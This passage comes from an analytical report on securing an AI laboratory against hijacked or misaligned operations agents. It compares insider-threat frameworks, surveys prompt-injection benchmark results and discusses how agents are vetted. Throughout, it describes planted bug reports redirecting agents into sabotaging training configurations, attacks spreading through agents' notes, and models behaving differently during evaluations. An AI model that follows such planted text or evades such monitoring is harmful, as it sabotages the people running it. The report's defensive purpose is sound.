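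The account model is less reliable as a diagnosis. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the manipulation of an authorised agent separately from the theft of a credential. An unfamiliar location or device may expose a stolen key, but in a hijacking the right agent uses the right key from the usual machine, and there may be nobody to lock out. Defenders of the account model can fairly reply that manipulation and theft may be parts of a single attack, as they probably were at Cline, and that a team that rules out theft too early could miss the theft that follows.

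A more cautious option is to treat the agent as untrusted code. Anything the agent reads might alter what it does, so the laboratory would run it in an isolated environment, without valuable credentials, and inspect all its output. This works well for some tasks. For example, an agent that only has to reproduce a reported fault could do so on a disposable machine with no connection to the cluster.

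But the laboratory uses its agents to repair real training jobs, which complete isolation would prevent. Once the laboratory lets an agent's edits out of the isolated environment, it is again trusting the agent, or whatever checks the edits. Isolation also provides no way to tell whether permitted actions add up to something harmful. Chu describes sequences of tool calls that the organisation has authorised individually, but whose combined effect goes beyond anything it meant to allow.

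Others doubt that a new category is necessary. The summary of Cosgrove's (2026) opinion piece, *AI agents don't create new risk. They inherit it*, describes agents as amplifying existing risks through inherited access. Guidance from national cyber agencies, ASD's ACSC and its partners, similarly treats agent security as part of wider cybersecurity governance, not as a separate discipline, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

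In the laboratory, this would mean asking why a single account can change a training configuration without a second check. An engineer could have abused the same weakness before the laboratory used any agents. Requiring a second check would protect against spies, careless staff, stolen keys and hijacked agents, which is a strong argument for doing it first.

The weakness of this position is that an old permission can become more dangerous when it gets easier to abuse. Suppose 20 engineers could edit configurations unchecked, and the laboratory accepted the risk because a hostile state would have had to corrupt one of them. If 200 agents that read strangers' text receive the same permission, that reason no longer holds, because the state may only have to write a convincing bug report.

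### What each model leads a defender to expect

The models differ most in what they imply about an incident. The table includes the misaligned agent because that is what Pistillo et al. and Chu mean by an AI insider.

| Threat model | When behaviour changes | How many copies change together | Does deterrence work? | Whom or what to investigate | Which control comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
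| Human insider | Usually after joining, and it may last for years | One person, or a few who collude | Sometimes, on the person and the recruiter | The employee's actions, motives and contacts | Vetting, then monitoring |
| Misaligned agent | During training or through later drift | Potentially every copy of the model | No outsider to deter | The model and how its developer trained it | Testing and monitoring |
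| Confused deputy | It doesn't; the deputy uses its authority for the wrong party | Every copy that handles the same request | Only on the outsider | Who supplied the request, and whose authority it used | Limits on authority |
| Compromised account | At the takeover, until the owner regains control | One account, or all that share a key | Only on the outsider | Logins and the history of the key | Revoking access |
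| Untrusted code | It was never trustworthy | Every machine that runs it | Only on the outsider | The code's author and how it got in | Isolation |
| Inherited risk | When the organisation grants too much access | Every agent with that access | Depends on who exploits the weakness | Whoever approved the access | Correcting permissions |

A hijacked agent doesn't match any single row. Its behaviour changes when it reads the text. This is closest to an account takeover, but the change can reverse without anyone intervening. If the agent saved the instruction in its memory, the change can return after the laboratory thinks the matter is closed.

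Treating agents like human insiders misleads most when there are many copies of the same model. If 20 engineers learned of a foreign agent's offer, their employer would not expect them all to accept together, but copies of the same model are unlikely to act independently. Suppose 20 of the laboratory's agents open the planted report, and each has a 10% chance of obeying it. If the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one agent obeyed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If instead either all 20 obeyed or none did, the chance would be only 10%, but a success would give the outsider 20 agents at once. Real figures would probably lie between these extremes.

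Agents can also pass an attack on to other agents. Chu describes an experiment in which a crafted image given to a single agent spread to more than a million others. The attacker needed no access to the channels between agents, because each compromised agent forwarded the image in its normal messages. The laboratory's agents might spread an attack in a similar way through the repair notes they leave for each other. Chu adds that using models from different families can slow the spread, since an attack that works on one family may fail on another.

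Deterrence has to work on the outsider. Martin and Mercer propose persuading hostile actors that any attempt to insert, recruit or manipulate an AI insider would fail and that the target would expose it. The threat of exposure seems weak when the attacker needs only an anonymous account on a public bug tracker. Bargury could not identify the person behind the Cline attack with certainty, even with a public archive to search. Convincing an attacker that the attempt would fail is more promising, but it depends on the laboratory's defences working.

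### Recruiting a spy and redirecting an agent

A state that wants a human insider has to find someone willing who has the right access or could get it. Martin and Mercer list manipulation, direction and coercion as the means, all of which exploit ordinary psychological and emotional weaknesses. The state must then stay in contact without exposing the spy. Most known insiders turn after joining an organisation, and Martin and Mercer describe deliberate infiltration as less common.

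Pistillo and colleagues give six people as examples of insiders with authorised access, two of whom were convicted of spying for a foreign state. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official with access to counterintelligence data, offered his services to Soviet intelligence and was paid in cash and diamonds. He spied on and off for more than 20 years before his arrest in 2001. Cuban intelligence recruited Ana Montes before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She became the agency's senior Cuba analyst, with access to the identities of US covert agents, and worked for Cuba out of political conviction until her arrest in 2001.

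These cases show that a state can gain a great deal from a person but may have little control over whether or when it gets one. Hanssen volunteered, so Moscow did not have to find him, but it could not have arranged for someone like him to come forward. Cuba had to wait while Montes built a career. Both spies were eventually caught, so they may not be typical of those who were not.

To redirect an agent, the state has to learn what the agent reads, write text that the model will follow, put it where the agent will find it, and wait. It doesn't have to pay a salary, meet anyone in secret, or worry that a recruit's conscience will trouble them later. It can also try again with different wording and plant the text in many places at once.

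Failing to recruit an employee and failing to hijack an agent also have different consequences. An employee who refuses an approach can report it, describe the recruiter and help investigators. An agent that ignores planted text may carry on with its work without reporting it. The laboratory will still have evidence of the attempt if it keeps what its agents read. David C thinks an attacker will probably have to refine an attack through trial and error, and that the failed tool calls could give defenders an early warning. A state that can rehearse on a similar agent elsewhere would leave fewer of these traces.

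In other respects a person is far more useful to an attacker. Hanssen could judge which secrets were worth passing on. A human insider can also explain an odd decision to a suspicious colleague, adapt when a procedure changes, and tell the attacker whether the sabotage worked. A planted bug report can do none of this, so the attacker must guess the laboratory's circumstances in advance and may never find out whether an agent read it.

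A state's easiest plan may be to combine a human insider with a hijacked agent. An employee who would never sabotage a training run might agree to pass on details that an outsider would otherwise have to guess, and passing them on leaves no trace in the configuration files. A laboratory that investigates the hijacking purely as a software problem could miss the employee who made it possible.

### Choosing a model for each decision

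The laboratory should treat its agents as insiders when deciding who is responsible for the risk. They have authorised access, an outsider can direct them, and they can do as much harm as a well-placed employee. Including them in the insider-risk programme also makes it less likely that neither the insider-risk team nor the security team will deal with a hijacked agent. The security team should share responsibility, because insider-risk staff will rarely know how text reaches an agent.

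The confused deputy is a more useful concept when the laboratory sets permissions. For each action an agent can take, an engineer can ask whose words might cause it. If the answer includes strangers, and the action could spoil a training run unnoticed, the agent has too much authority for that task. If a task requires no authority over real systems, the laboratory can go further and treat the agent as untrusted code.

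The inherited-risk view helps the laboratory set priorities. A second check on configuration changes would be worth having even if no one ever hijacked an agent, so the laboratory can justify it without first settling how likely hijacking is. But the laboratory should not assume that controls adequate for 20 engineers are adequate for 200 agents.

In the first hours of an incident, the laboratory should first treat the agent as a compromised account, because a thief can keep using a stolen key while the cause is investigated. Cline's missed key is an example of this danger. The laboratory should preserve the agent's inputs and memory before resetting anything, then look for the text that changed the agent's behaviour and for other copies of the agent that read it. Failing to find such text makes misalignment, a backdoor or misuse by staff more likely.

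The human model still fits any employee who may have helped, but questions about motive are not useful for the agent. An investigator can ask the agent why it made the edit, and the answer may offer a lead, but it is not a confession. Martin and Mercer warn against reading a model's step-by-step explanation as a literal account of how it reached its conclusion. They add that people's explanations of their own decisions can also be unreliable.

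## Checking which parts of an insider-risk programme apply to agents

Organisations design insider-risk programmes around employees, who have a work history, a manager, colleagues and something to lose. If the laboratory adds its 200 operations agents to such a programme, some measures will work as before, but others will have no effect because they rely on things that agents lack. The official frameworks give little help in telling which measures are which.

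### What the main frameworks require

The US national insider threat policy of November 2012 came with minimum standards for federal agencies. The standards, included in ODNI's collection of the founding documents, require each agency to name a senior official to run its programme, gather information from across the agency for central analysis, and monitor what users do on classified networks. Employees with security clearances must take insider-threat training within 30 days of starting work or gaining access to classified information, and every year after that. A laboratory that handles no classified information would adopt the standards by choice, but they are a sensible model for one that a foreign state might target.

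The standards also list the records programme staff should be able to consult. Counterintelligence and security offices supply polygraph results, travel records, reports of foreign contacts and financial disclosures. Human resources (HR) supplies personnel, payroll and disciplinary files. Information security staff supply usernames, levels of network access and audit data. An analyst who opened a case on an operations agent would find information about it only in the information security records. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), which helps agencies carry out the standards, still has chapters on employee training, access to information, monitoring of users, and central analysis and response.

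The seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) is often called the CERT guide, after the Carnegie Mellon University group behind it. It bases its 22 recommended practices on a collection of more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. That is a lot of evidence for this field, but no court can convict an agent, so a hijacking could appear in the collection only if investigators had caught a person behind it.

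About seven of the 22 practices deal with people as employees, covering hiring, the working environment, social media, stress, awareness training, termination and incentives. Most of the others deal with systems, such as controlling system changes, keeping secure backups and limiting what each account can reach. These would apply to an agent with little modification, so a laboratory that already follows them has some protection against hijacked agents.

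NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, divides in a similar way. It calls for an insider threat programme with an incident team from several disciplines, and its personnel controls cover screening, access agreements, transfers, termination and sanctions. All of these presuppose an employee. Its least-privilege control, which limits each person or program to the access its current task needs, also covers software processes that act for a user, so it already applies to agents.

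CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, first published in 2020 and revised on 9 September 2026, is for organisations of any kind. *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (Edwards, 2026) lists new material on remote work, access control, visitor screening, employees who leave on bad terms, and AI used to manipulate or deceive people. Infosecurity Magazine and SecureWorld also described the AI material as covering only manipulation and deception.

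Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) shows that this description was too narrow. It reports that CISA also warns, in the AI section, that insiders with privileged access could poison training data, alter a model's parameters or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI tools. CISA advises training employees in the use of AI, securing existing tools, classifying sensitive data and reviewing the agreements that govern AI systems. The revised guide therefore covers sabotage of a model, the harm that the laboratory fears most, but it treats the saboteur as an employee. None of these accounts mentions the guide treating an AI agent as the insider.

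### How a person becomes an insider

Much of the work on human insiders assumes that people turn against their organisation gradually. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) describes a "critical path" that leads an employee towards a hostile act. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* summarises the parts of this path as personal predispositions, stress, concerning behaviour, a poor response by the organisation, and the "crime script", the series of steps by which the insider carries out the act.

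Suppose one of the laboratory's engineers broke confidentiality rules in an earlier job, which counts as a predisposition. A missed promotion and growing debts add stress. The engineer starts quarrelling with colleagues and copying files unrelated to the job. The manager avoids the subject for months, then humiliates the engineer in a meeting. When a foreign recruiter makes an offer, the engineer accepts.

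The stages can overlap or come in a different order, and a bad response from the employer can do harm at any point. Many people with debts and grievances never hurt their employer, so an employer cannot identify a spy from the model alone. The model is useful because each stage gives the employer a chance to notice and step in by offering help, reducing access or opening an inquiry.

A hijacking offers no such series of chances. An operations agent can go from honest work to sabotage in the time it takes to read a bug report. A manager who had reviewed its record that morning would have found nothing wrong, because it was still working honestly. Its only relevant predisposition is a readiness to follow instructions, which all 200 copies share. Insider investigations are also usually too slow. Security Today reports that CISA cites research putting the average time to contain an insider incident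 at 81 days, and a sabotaged training run could finish well before that.

Parts of the model are still useful if the laboratory applies them to the attacker and to itself. The attacker follows a script, from learning what the agents read to planting the text. A poor organisational response can turn a known weakness into an incident, as Cline's silence after Khan's report very probably did. The closest equivalent of concerning behaviour is a record of earlier failed attempts.

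### The measures one by one

The table rates how well each of nine common measures would work against a hijacked agent. The rating usually depends on an assumption about people that the frameworks did not need to state.

| Measure | Verdict | What it assumes about people | What the laboratory could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of critical assets | Transfers | Nothing, since it describes what is worth protecting | List training configurations, the folders that training jobs read, and the agents' own keys and memory |
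| Named owner | Needs changing | Every insider has a manager who knows their work | Name a person who answers for each group of agents and its access |
| Screening | Needs changing | A person's past is a guide to their future conduct | Test how the model responds to hostile text, and repeat the tests after changes |
| Training | Needs changing | People who learn to recognise a trick will usually apply the lesson | Teach staff how a hijacking works, and treat training of the model as a partial defence |
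| Deterrence | Fails | People fear discovery and punishment | Direct it at staff who could misuse an agent or help an outsider |
| Reporting by colleagues | Needs changing | Colleagues know each other well enough to notice a change | Ask agents to flag suspicious text, and give outside researchers a way to report flaws |
| Monitoring | Needs changing | Harmful acts stand out from a person's normal work | Record what each agent read as well as what it did |
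| Joint HR and legal team | Needs changing | HR holds useful records and can act on them | Keep the lawyers, and add engineers who understand the agents |
| Removal of access on leaving | Needs changing | The insider leaves on a known date | Make keys expire after each task, and clear stored notes and shared files when an agent retires |

**Inventory.** Gardner and colleagues' first practice is to know and protect critical assets. Agents change this measure least, though they may add to the list of assets. Few people would have called Cline's shared cache a critical asset before the attack. The laboratory needs to list shared stores like that one as well as the obviously valuable files.

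**Training.** The minimum standards require staff to learn how adversaries recruit insiders, what the warning signs are and how to report them. The laboratory can add a lesson on how a bug report can redirect an agent, so that engineers consider that possibility when they see an odd edit. It can also give all 200 copies of the agent a new instruction at once, whereas each employee has to attend the course. But no instruction can guarantee that the model will ignore the next planted bug report, and a badly worded instruction would mislead every copy.

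The minimum standards rely heavily on deterrence. Cleared employees sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor their activity and use the results against them in criminal, security or administrative proceedings. Network banners repeat the warning. These warnings can deter people who know about the monitoring, expect it to catch them and care about the consequences, but an agent has no job, liberty or reputation to lose.

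The outsider who wrote the bug report would never see a warning in the agent's instructions, but the warning might still change what the model does, because any text can. ASD's ACSC and its partners note that agents may behave differently during evaluations, so a model that reads about monitoring might act more cautiously. The laboratory could not depend on this effect, which would also make good test results harder to interpret.

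Rewards are no better suited to hijacked agents. Gardner and colleagues recommend positive incentives for staff, noting that employees who feel supported by their organisation tend to misbehave less. An agent that follows planted text has not become disaffected, so trying to restore its loyalty would not address the problem.

Deterrence still works on the people around an agent. Agreements and warning banners can discourage an engineer from misusing an agent or selling a description of its instructions, if the engineer knows that the laboratory records who gave each agent its task and who opened the files describing it. They have little effect if everyone sends requests to the agents through one shared account.

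**Reporting by colleagues.** Engineers see the agents' output, but when 200 agents are doing routine repairs, they have little reason to look closely at any one. The agents could flag text that seems to contain instructions for them, but ordinary bug reports would set off many false alarms. A hijacked agent might also fail to flag the text that hijacked it. Outsiders may provide better warnings, as Khan did for Cline. A laboratory can publish an address for such reports and make one person responsible for answering them.

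Monitoring agents raises fewer privacy problems than monitoring staff. For staff, the minimum standards require agencies to consult lawyers and civil liberties officials and to restrict who sees monitoring records, and Gardner and colleagues discuss the demands of European data protection law. The laboratory can record everything an agent reads and does without intruding on an employee's private life, but the logs will include messages from engineers, so they need some protection.

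The volume of material is a bigger obstacle. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce very large logs, much of which may be repetitive. Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that insider threats are like "needles in boxes of needles". A hostile edit among thousands of legitimate repairs would be similarly hard to find.

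**Joint team.** Security Today reports that CISA recommends a team drawn from physical security, HR, information technology, legal and privacy. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams* (2026) reports that CISA had already published separate advice on assembling such a team. HR can suspend an employee, but it keeps no files on agents and has no power over them. The CERT guide's list of participants fits agents better because it includes data owners and software engineers. HR should stay on the team in case an employee helped the attacker. The engineers who investigate the agent don't need to see anyone's disciplinary record, so the laboratory should keep HR files separate from the files on the agent.

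**Leaving.** When an employee leaves against their will, CISA advises organisations to coordinate with security and IT staff, remove physical and remote access, recover equipment and prevent unescorted visits. An agent has no equipment to return, but its access may remain after it is gone, as happened with the key that Cline missed. The laboratory would do better to treat the end of every task as a departure and have the agent's key expire then, so that nobody has to remember to revoke it later.

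### What the joint agency guidance supplies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the joint guidance from six agencies that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, provides much of what the insider frameworks lack. The agencies acknowledge that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents. They don't go through an insider-risk programme to say which parts fail, but they describe five categories of risk:

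- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone poses as the agent. In the agencies' example, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that it uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments while the logs look legitimate.
- **Design and configuration:** the organisation sets the system up insecurely, for instance by checking an agent's permissions once at start-up and relying on that answer from then on.
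- **Behaviour:** the agent acts in ways that its deployer did not intend, whether by taking a harmful shortcut or by following an attacker's instructions.
- **Structural:** an error or attack spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** long chains of decisions and scattered logs make it difficult to establish what caused an action and who is responsible.

One hijacking at the laboratory could involve all five categories. The agent follows the planted report, has permission to edit the configuration, and works in a system that never checks whose text prompted the edit. It may then pass the instruction to other copies of itself through its repair notes, and leave a log entry that looks like routine maintenance. The categories are therefore more useful for reviewing a system in advance than for classifying an incident afterwards.

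The agencies advise limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they also describe safeguards for dangerous work, such as human approval combined with agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions. The two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile unless the safeguards are meant for organisations that will go further than the agencies recommend, or for later, when standards have matured. The agencies note that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

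For the laboratory, the limit is easier to apply to tasks than to whole agents. The agencies suggest classifying actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Finding the cause of a failed job might fall within the limit if the logs contain nothing secret. Editing a training configuration would not, because the damage could be large and hard to reverse. The laboratory could let its agents diagnose faults and propose repairs, and have engineers make the edits. This would be slower, but the agencies advise organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

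The guidance is most specific about identity and privilege. Each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates. The organisation should keep a registry of approved agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and refuse access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Permissions should cover only the resources, operations and time that a task requires. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and should prove their identity again before each privileged action.

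With 200 separate identities, the laboratory could tell which copy made an edit and suspend that copy's access without stopping the rest. A stolen key would soon expire. But a hijacked agent would still pass every identity check. The agencies also recommend that agents prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. A hijacked agent would pass that test too, since the attacker has changed only what the model reads.

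The agencies also recommend that logs record which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, which is more useful for tracing a hijacking. Neither the minimum standards nor the CERT guide's list of practices contains an equivalent for employees. This is unsurprising, since no employer could record everything an employee had read before making a decision.

### Where a hijacked agent falls between the frameworks

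CISA's revised guide, according to Security Today, covers employees who sabotage training data and models. The joint guidance covers hijacked agents, but its examples of harm are mostly leaks, fraudulent payments and disabled defences. It treats poisoned training data as a threat to the agent itself. Neither document seems to cover a hijacked agent that quietly alters the training of another model, which is what the laboratory fears.

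Both also omit the case of a human insider who helps an outsider hijack an agent. The six agencies consider an employee who misuses an agent directly, but not one who tells a foreign state which bug reports the agents read. They recommend testing agents against attacks, but they don't set an attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal) above which an organisation should refuse an agent access.

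Guidance written for AI developers has a similar gap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) proposes a standard for developers' reports on risks from models they use internally. The standard is organised around two threats, AI models that misbehave on their own initiative and human insiders, and covers the means, motive and opportunity of each. It leaves out attacks by outsiders unless an insider colludes, on the grounds that stealing an internal model is probably no easier than stealing a publicly released one.

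That reasoning applies to theft, but an outsider who wants to sabotage a training run doesn't need to steal anything, and internal agents with access to the cluster may offer a route that no public model does. A report in this format could also be falsely reassuring. Delaney and colleagues suggest assessing motive through tests that tempt a model to misbehave and through records of staff vetting and security violations. A laboratory with a well-behaved model and honest staff would find no motive in either, because the motive would belong to someone outside.

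The wording of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models could close the gap. As Delaney and colleagues quote it, the code requires developers that sign it to protect against insider threats, including "sabotage carried out by models". The phrase doesn't specify why a model commits sabotage, so it could reasonably include a model that an outsider has redirected. This is one reading of a short passage, and the code binds only its signatories.

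Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report their insider-threat measures to regulators confidentially, because a public account could help a malicious insider. The same caution makes sense for hijacking, since a public report that named the model behind the operations agents and the sites they read would save a hostile state much of its preparation.

### Who should own the risk

The six agencies tell organisations to define risk ownership for agents in their policies, but do not say who the owner should be. They recommend managing AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks, which suggests the owner should be the head of security. The owner's job could follow the minimum standards, under which a senior official oversees the programme, recommends its resources, and reports every year to the head of the agency on risks and obstacles. The programme also manages responses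 centrally and documents each case.

In the laboratory, the head of security is a better owner than the head of the team that runs the cluster, provided that the job comes with authority to refuse or withdraw an agent's access, including access for all 200 copies at once. The head of the cluster team understands the agents best and could fix most weaknesses without asking anyone. But the team uses the agents to keep the cluster busy, and every restriction on them makes this harder, so its head would be under constant pressure to approve more permissions.

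The cluster team should still name an engineer for each group of agents to keep a list of what the agents can read and change, and to explain why they need that access. Insider-risk staff should also hear about every suspected hijacking, so they can check whether anyone inside the laboratory helped.

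## Vetting an agent before giving it access

The laboratory's head of security has to decide whether the operations agents should have access at all. For people in sensitive jobs, organisations base that decision on vetting, which means checks they make before trusting someone and repeat afterwards. Testers now publish figures on how often attackers can hijack particular models, and employers have nothing comparable for job applicants. But the figures come from past attacks and may not show how well the laboratory's agents would resist a new one.

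### What investigators infer about a person

A security clearance is a prediction of someone's future conduct based mostly on their past. Martin and Mercer list the usual checks. Investigators verify the applicant's identity, look for a criminal record, and confirm the education and work history on the application. They may also look for large debts, psychological vulnerabilities and links to hostile groups. In the US, officials then judge the findings against a common set of guidelines.

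The prediction works only if character is fairly stable. Someone who has been honest with three employers will probably be honest with a fourth, and one letter from a stranger is unlikely to change that. But people change over the years, and most known insiders turned after they were hired. US agencies therefore vet their cleared staff continuously, under Trusted Workforce 2.0.

The evidence behind vetting is thin even for people. Martin and Mercer write that practitioners still struggle to find reliable early signs that someone will become an insider threat. Traits such as narcissism and psychopathy are associated with only a slightly higher risk. Vetting an agent should not have to provide more certainty than vetting a person ever has.

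Martin and Mercer sort protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures, such as screening, come before the organisation grants access. In-trust measures, such as monitoring and confidential reporting channels, come afterwards. Foundations, such as governance and culture, support both. In the laboratory, a hijacking test before deployment is a pre-trust measure, a log of what each agent reads is an in-trust measure, and the head of security's power to refuse access is a foundation.

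The division is useful, but the boundary between the first two groups is less clear for agents than for staff. An employer screens a person in depth once and then mostly watches, while the laboratory can repeat an agent's full screening at any time. Pistillo and colleagues recommend a similar approach for government. They want a model's reliability to be a "continuously validated operational condition" rather than a judgment officials make once, when they buy or deploy it.

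### Which checks have an equivalent for a model

Martin and Mercer acknowledge that none of the human checks maps directly onto an AI system, but they suggest several analogies. The table lists them, with an assessment of how much each helps against hijacking and related threats.

| Check on a person | Suggested equivalent | Where the analogy holds | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV | The model card, a developer's description of a model's purpose, intended users and test results | Both give a first account of origin and abilities | Both come from the party that wants to be trusted, and the card describes the model, not the agent that the laboratory builds around it |
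| Nationality and education | Where the developer designed and trained the model | A hostile state may have had influence over the developer | An outsider can also hijack a model from a friendly developer |
| Associates and debts | The training data, and the values the developer instilled later | Corrupt data may leave a backdoor or bad habits | A customer can seldom inspect the data |
| Criminal record | A register of wrongdoing by AI systems, which a public body could keep | Past incidents would help a buyer compare models | A popular model would collect more entries because more people attack it |
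| Psychological assessment | Tests of a model's "personality" | Models do have distinctive characteristics | Results so far are patchy, and a model's instructions largely shape its behaviour |

The model card is the most useful of these for assessing resistance to hijacking, but developers choose what goes into it. When VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures in March 2026, only one had published how attack success grows with repeated attempts, or how it differs with safeguards on and off. If a card has no such figures, the laboratory will have to measure the model's resistance itself.

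Checking identity documents also has a fairly good equivalent for AI agents, although Martin and Mercer don't propose one. If the laboratory runs a model on its own machines, it can compare the model file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the developer supplied. If it uses a model over the internet, it has to rely on the provider to say which model answered.

The biggest advantage of vetting software, which the analogies leave out, is that a laboratory can try the equivalent of a thousand different bribes on a model to see which ones work. It can also reset the model each time so that one attempt doesn't affect the next. An employer can't do this with an applicant. Martin and Mercer similarly call language models well suited to testing because they are "endlessly patient" and automated tests run quickly.

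### How testers measure resistance to hijacking

A hijacking test needs an ordinary task, a place where an attacker could put text, a harmful action the attacker wants the agent to take, and a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 such scenarios. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, used them in a public competition run with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several large AI developers. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for work such as finance or healthcare, in 15 it wrote code, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen.

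The harmful action was always close to the agent's current work. For example, an agent fixing a bug might be led to add a backdoor to the code. This resembles the laboratory's problem, where the hostile edit looks like another repair.

For each attempt, a participant saw the conversation so far, knew which harmful action to aim for, and wrote the planted text. The agent then continued its task, and a program checked whether it had taken that action. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if a language model also judged that the agent's final reply kept the attack hidden from the user.

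The second condition makes the attacker's task harder in the test than it would be in the laboratory. If an operations agent made the outsider's edit and truthfully reported it, the attack would count as a failure under the competition's usual rule but might well succeed in the laboratory.

In the competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. These rates cover all attempts, including experiments that participants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, about 13% succeeded.

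Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because a real attacker would rarely see the whole conversation. This holds for attackers with the same skill and time as the participants, but a state could have more of both, and a spy inside the laboratory could describe the conversations to an attacker.

The choice of attacker matters as much as the choice of scenario. The simplest test replays a fixed set of known attacks. A harder one uses adaptive attackers, people or software that revise their text after seeing how the model responds. In 2025 research by Nasr and colleagues, which Dziemian and colleagues cite, adaptive attacks got past defences whose makers had reported an attack success rate of 0% in their own, weaker tests.

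Testing in 2025 also showed that a model that usually resists a single attack can fail after repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a Gray Swan benchmark in which a single strong attack succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in the comparison.

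### Results from 2026

Gray Swan has kept the competition going. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the developer Reflection published in November, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. It also describes a three-week public contest with large prizes for hijacking production agents, meaning models inside the software that customers use. This contest should give better evidence about deployed agents than tests of a model alone.

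Gray Swan also turns the best attacks from the competition into a fixed benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from 1 September, gives results on a version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 9.2%, and most others fell between 24% and 53%.

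These numbers are far better than those of 2025, but they favour newly released models. Gray Swan chose attacks that had worked on several models in the competition, and Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets there. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to attacks that people wrote for other models, whereas a state that wanted to sabotage the laboratory would write attacks for the model the laboratory uses.

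A single model's score can also change a lot in a few weeks. In July, Anthropic reported a 15-attempt figure of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 28 scenarios. In September the figure was 4.8%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Gray Swan had added new attacks and Anthropic had begun to require its safety filters during outside tests. A laboratory that had approved Opus 5 on the July figure would still have had reason to reassess it.

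Anthropic also uses Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer models on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. For the September card, Gray Swan added a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models could reason at length before acting. "Probes" are Anthropic's extra filters, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

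| Model | Original Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test, not a realistic threat, because that version trained on the test scenarios. Real attackers don't usually know the target's set-up, and repeated attempts make them easier to notice. This reasoning is fair for most companies but weaker for an AI laboratory, since a hostile state could rehearse on a copy of the operations agent.

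The results for Fable 5.1 include responses from an older model, Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's system passes it requests that a safety filter flags as possibly involving a cyberattack. In the original Shade test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses recorded under Fable 5.1's name. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 it answered itself in the stronger test. A customer who vetted only Fable 5.1 would have missed the weaker model that answered many of the requests.

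Resistance also varies with the kind of task. In July, Claude Mythos 5 was among the best models on the Gray Swan benchmark, where 2.6% of attacks against it succeeded within 15 attempts. But in Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards off, 29.7% of single attempts against Mythos 5 succeeded, compared with 3.7% against Opus 5. The laboratory's agents read bug reports and edit files, so it should give most weight to coding results and little to a model's overall rank.

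Newer models have already replaced some of these. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, ten weeks after Fable 5.1. If clearing a model took several months, as it can for people, a newer model would often have replaced it before the process finished.

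### What a perfect score would prove

Suppose the laboratory runs 1,000 independent hijacking tests on its operations agent, and every attack fails. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p per attempt, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000 = 0.3%

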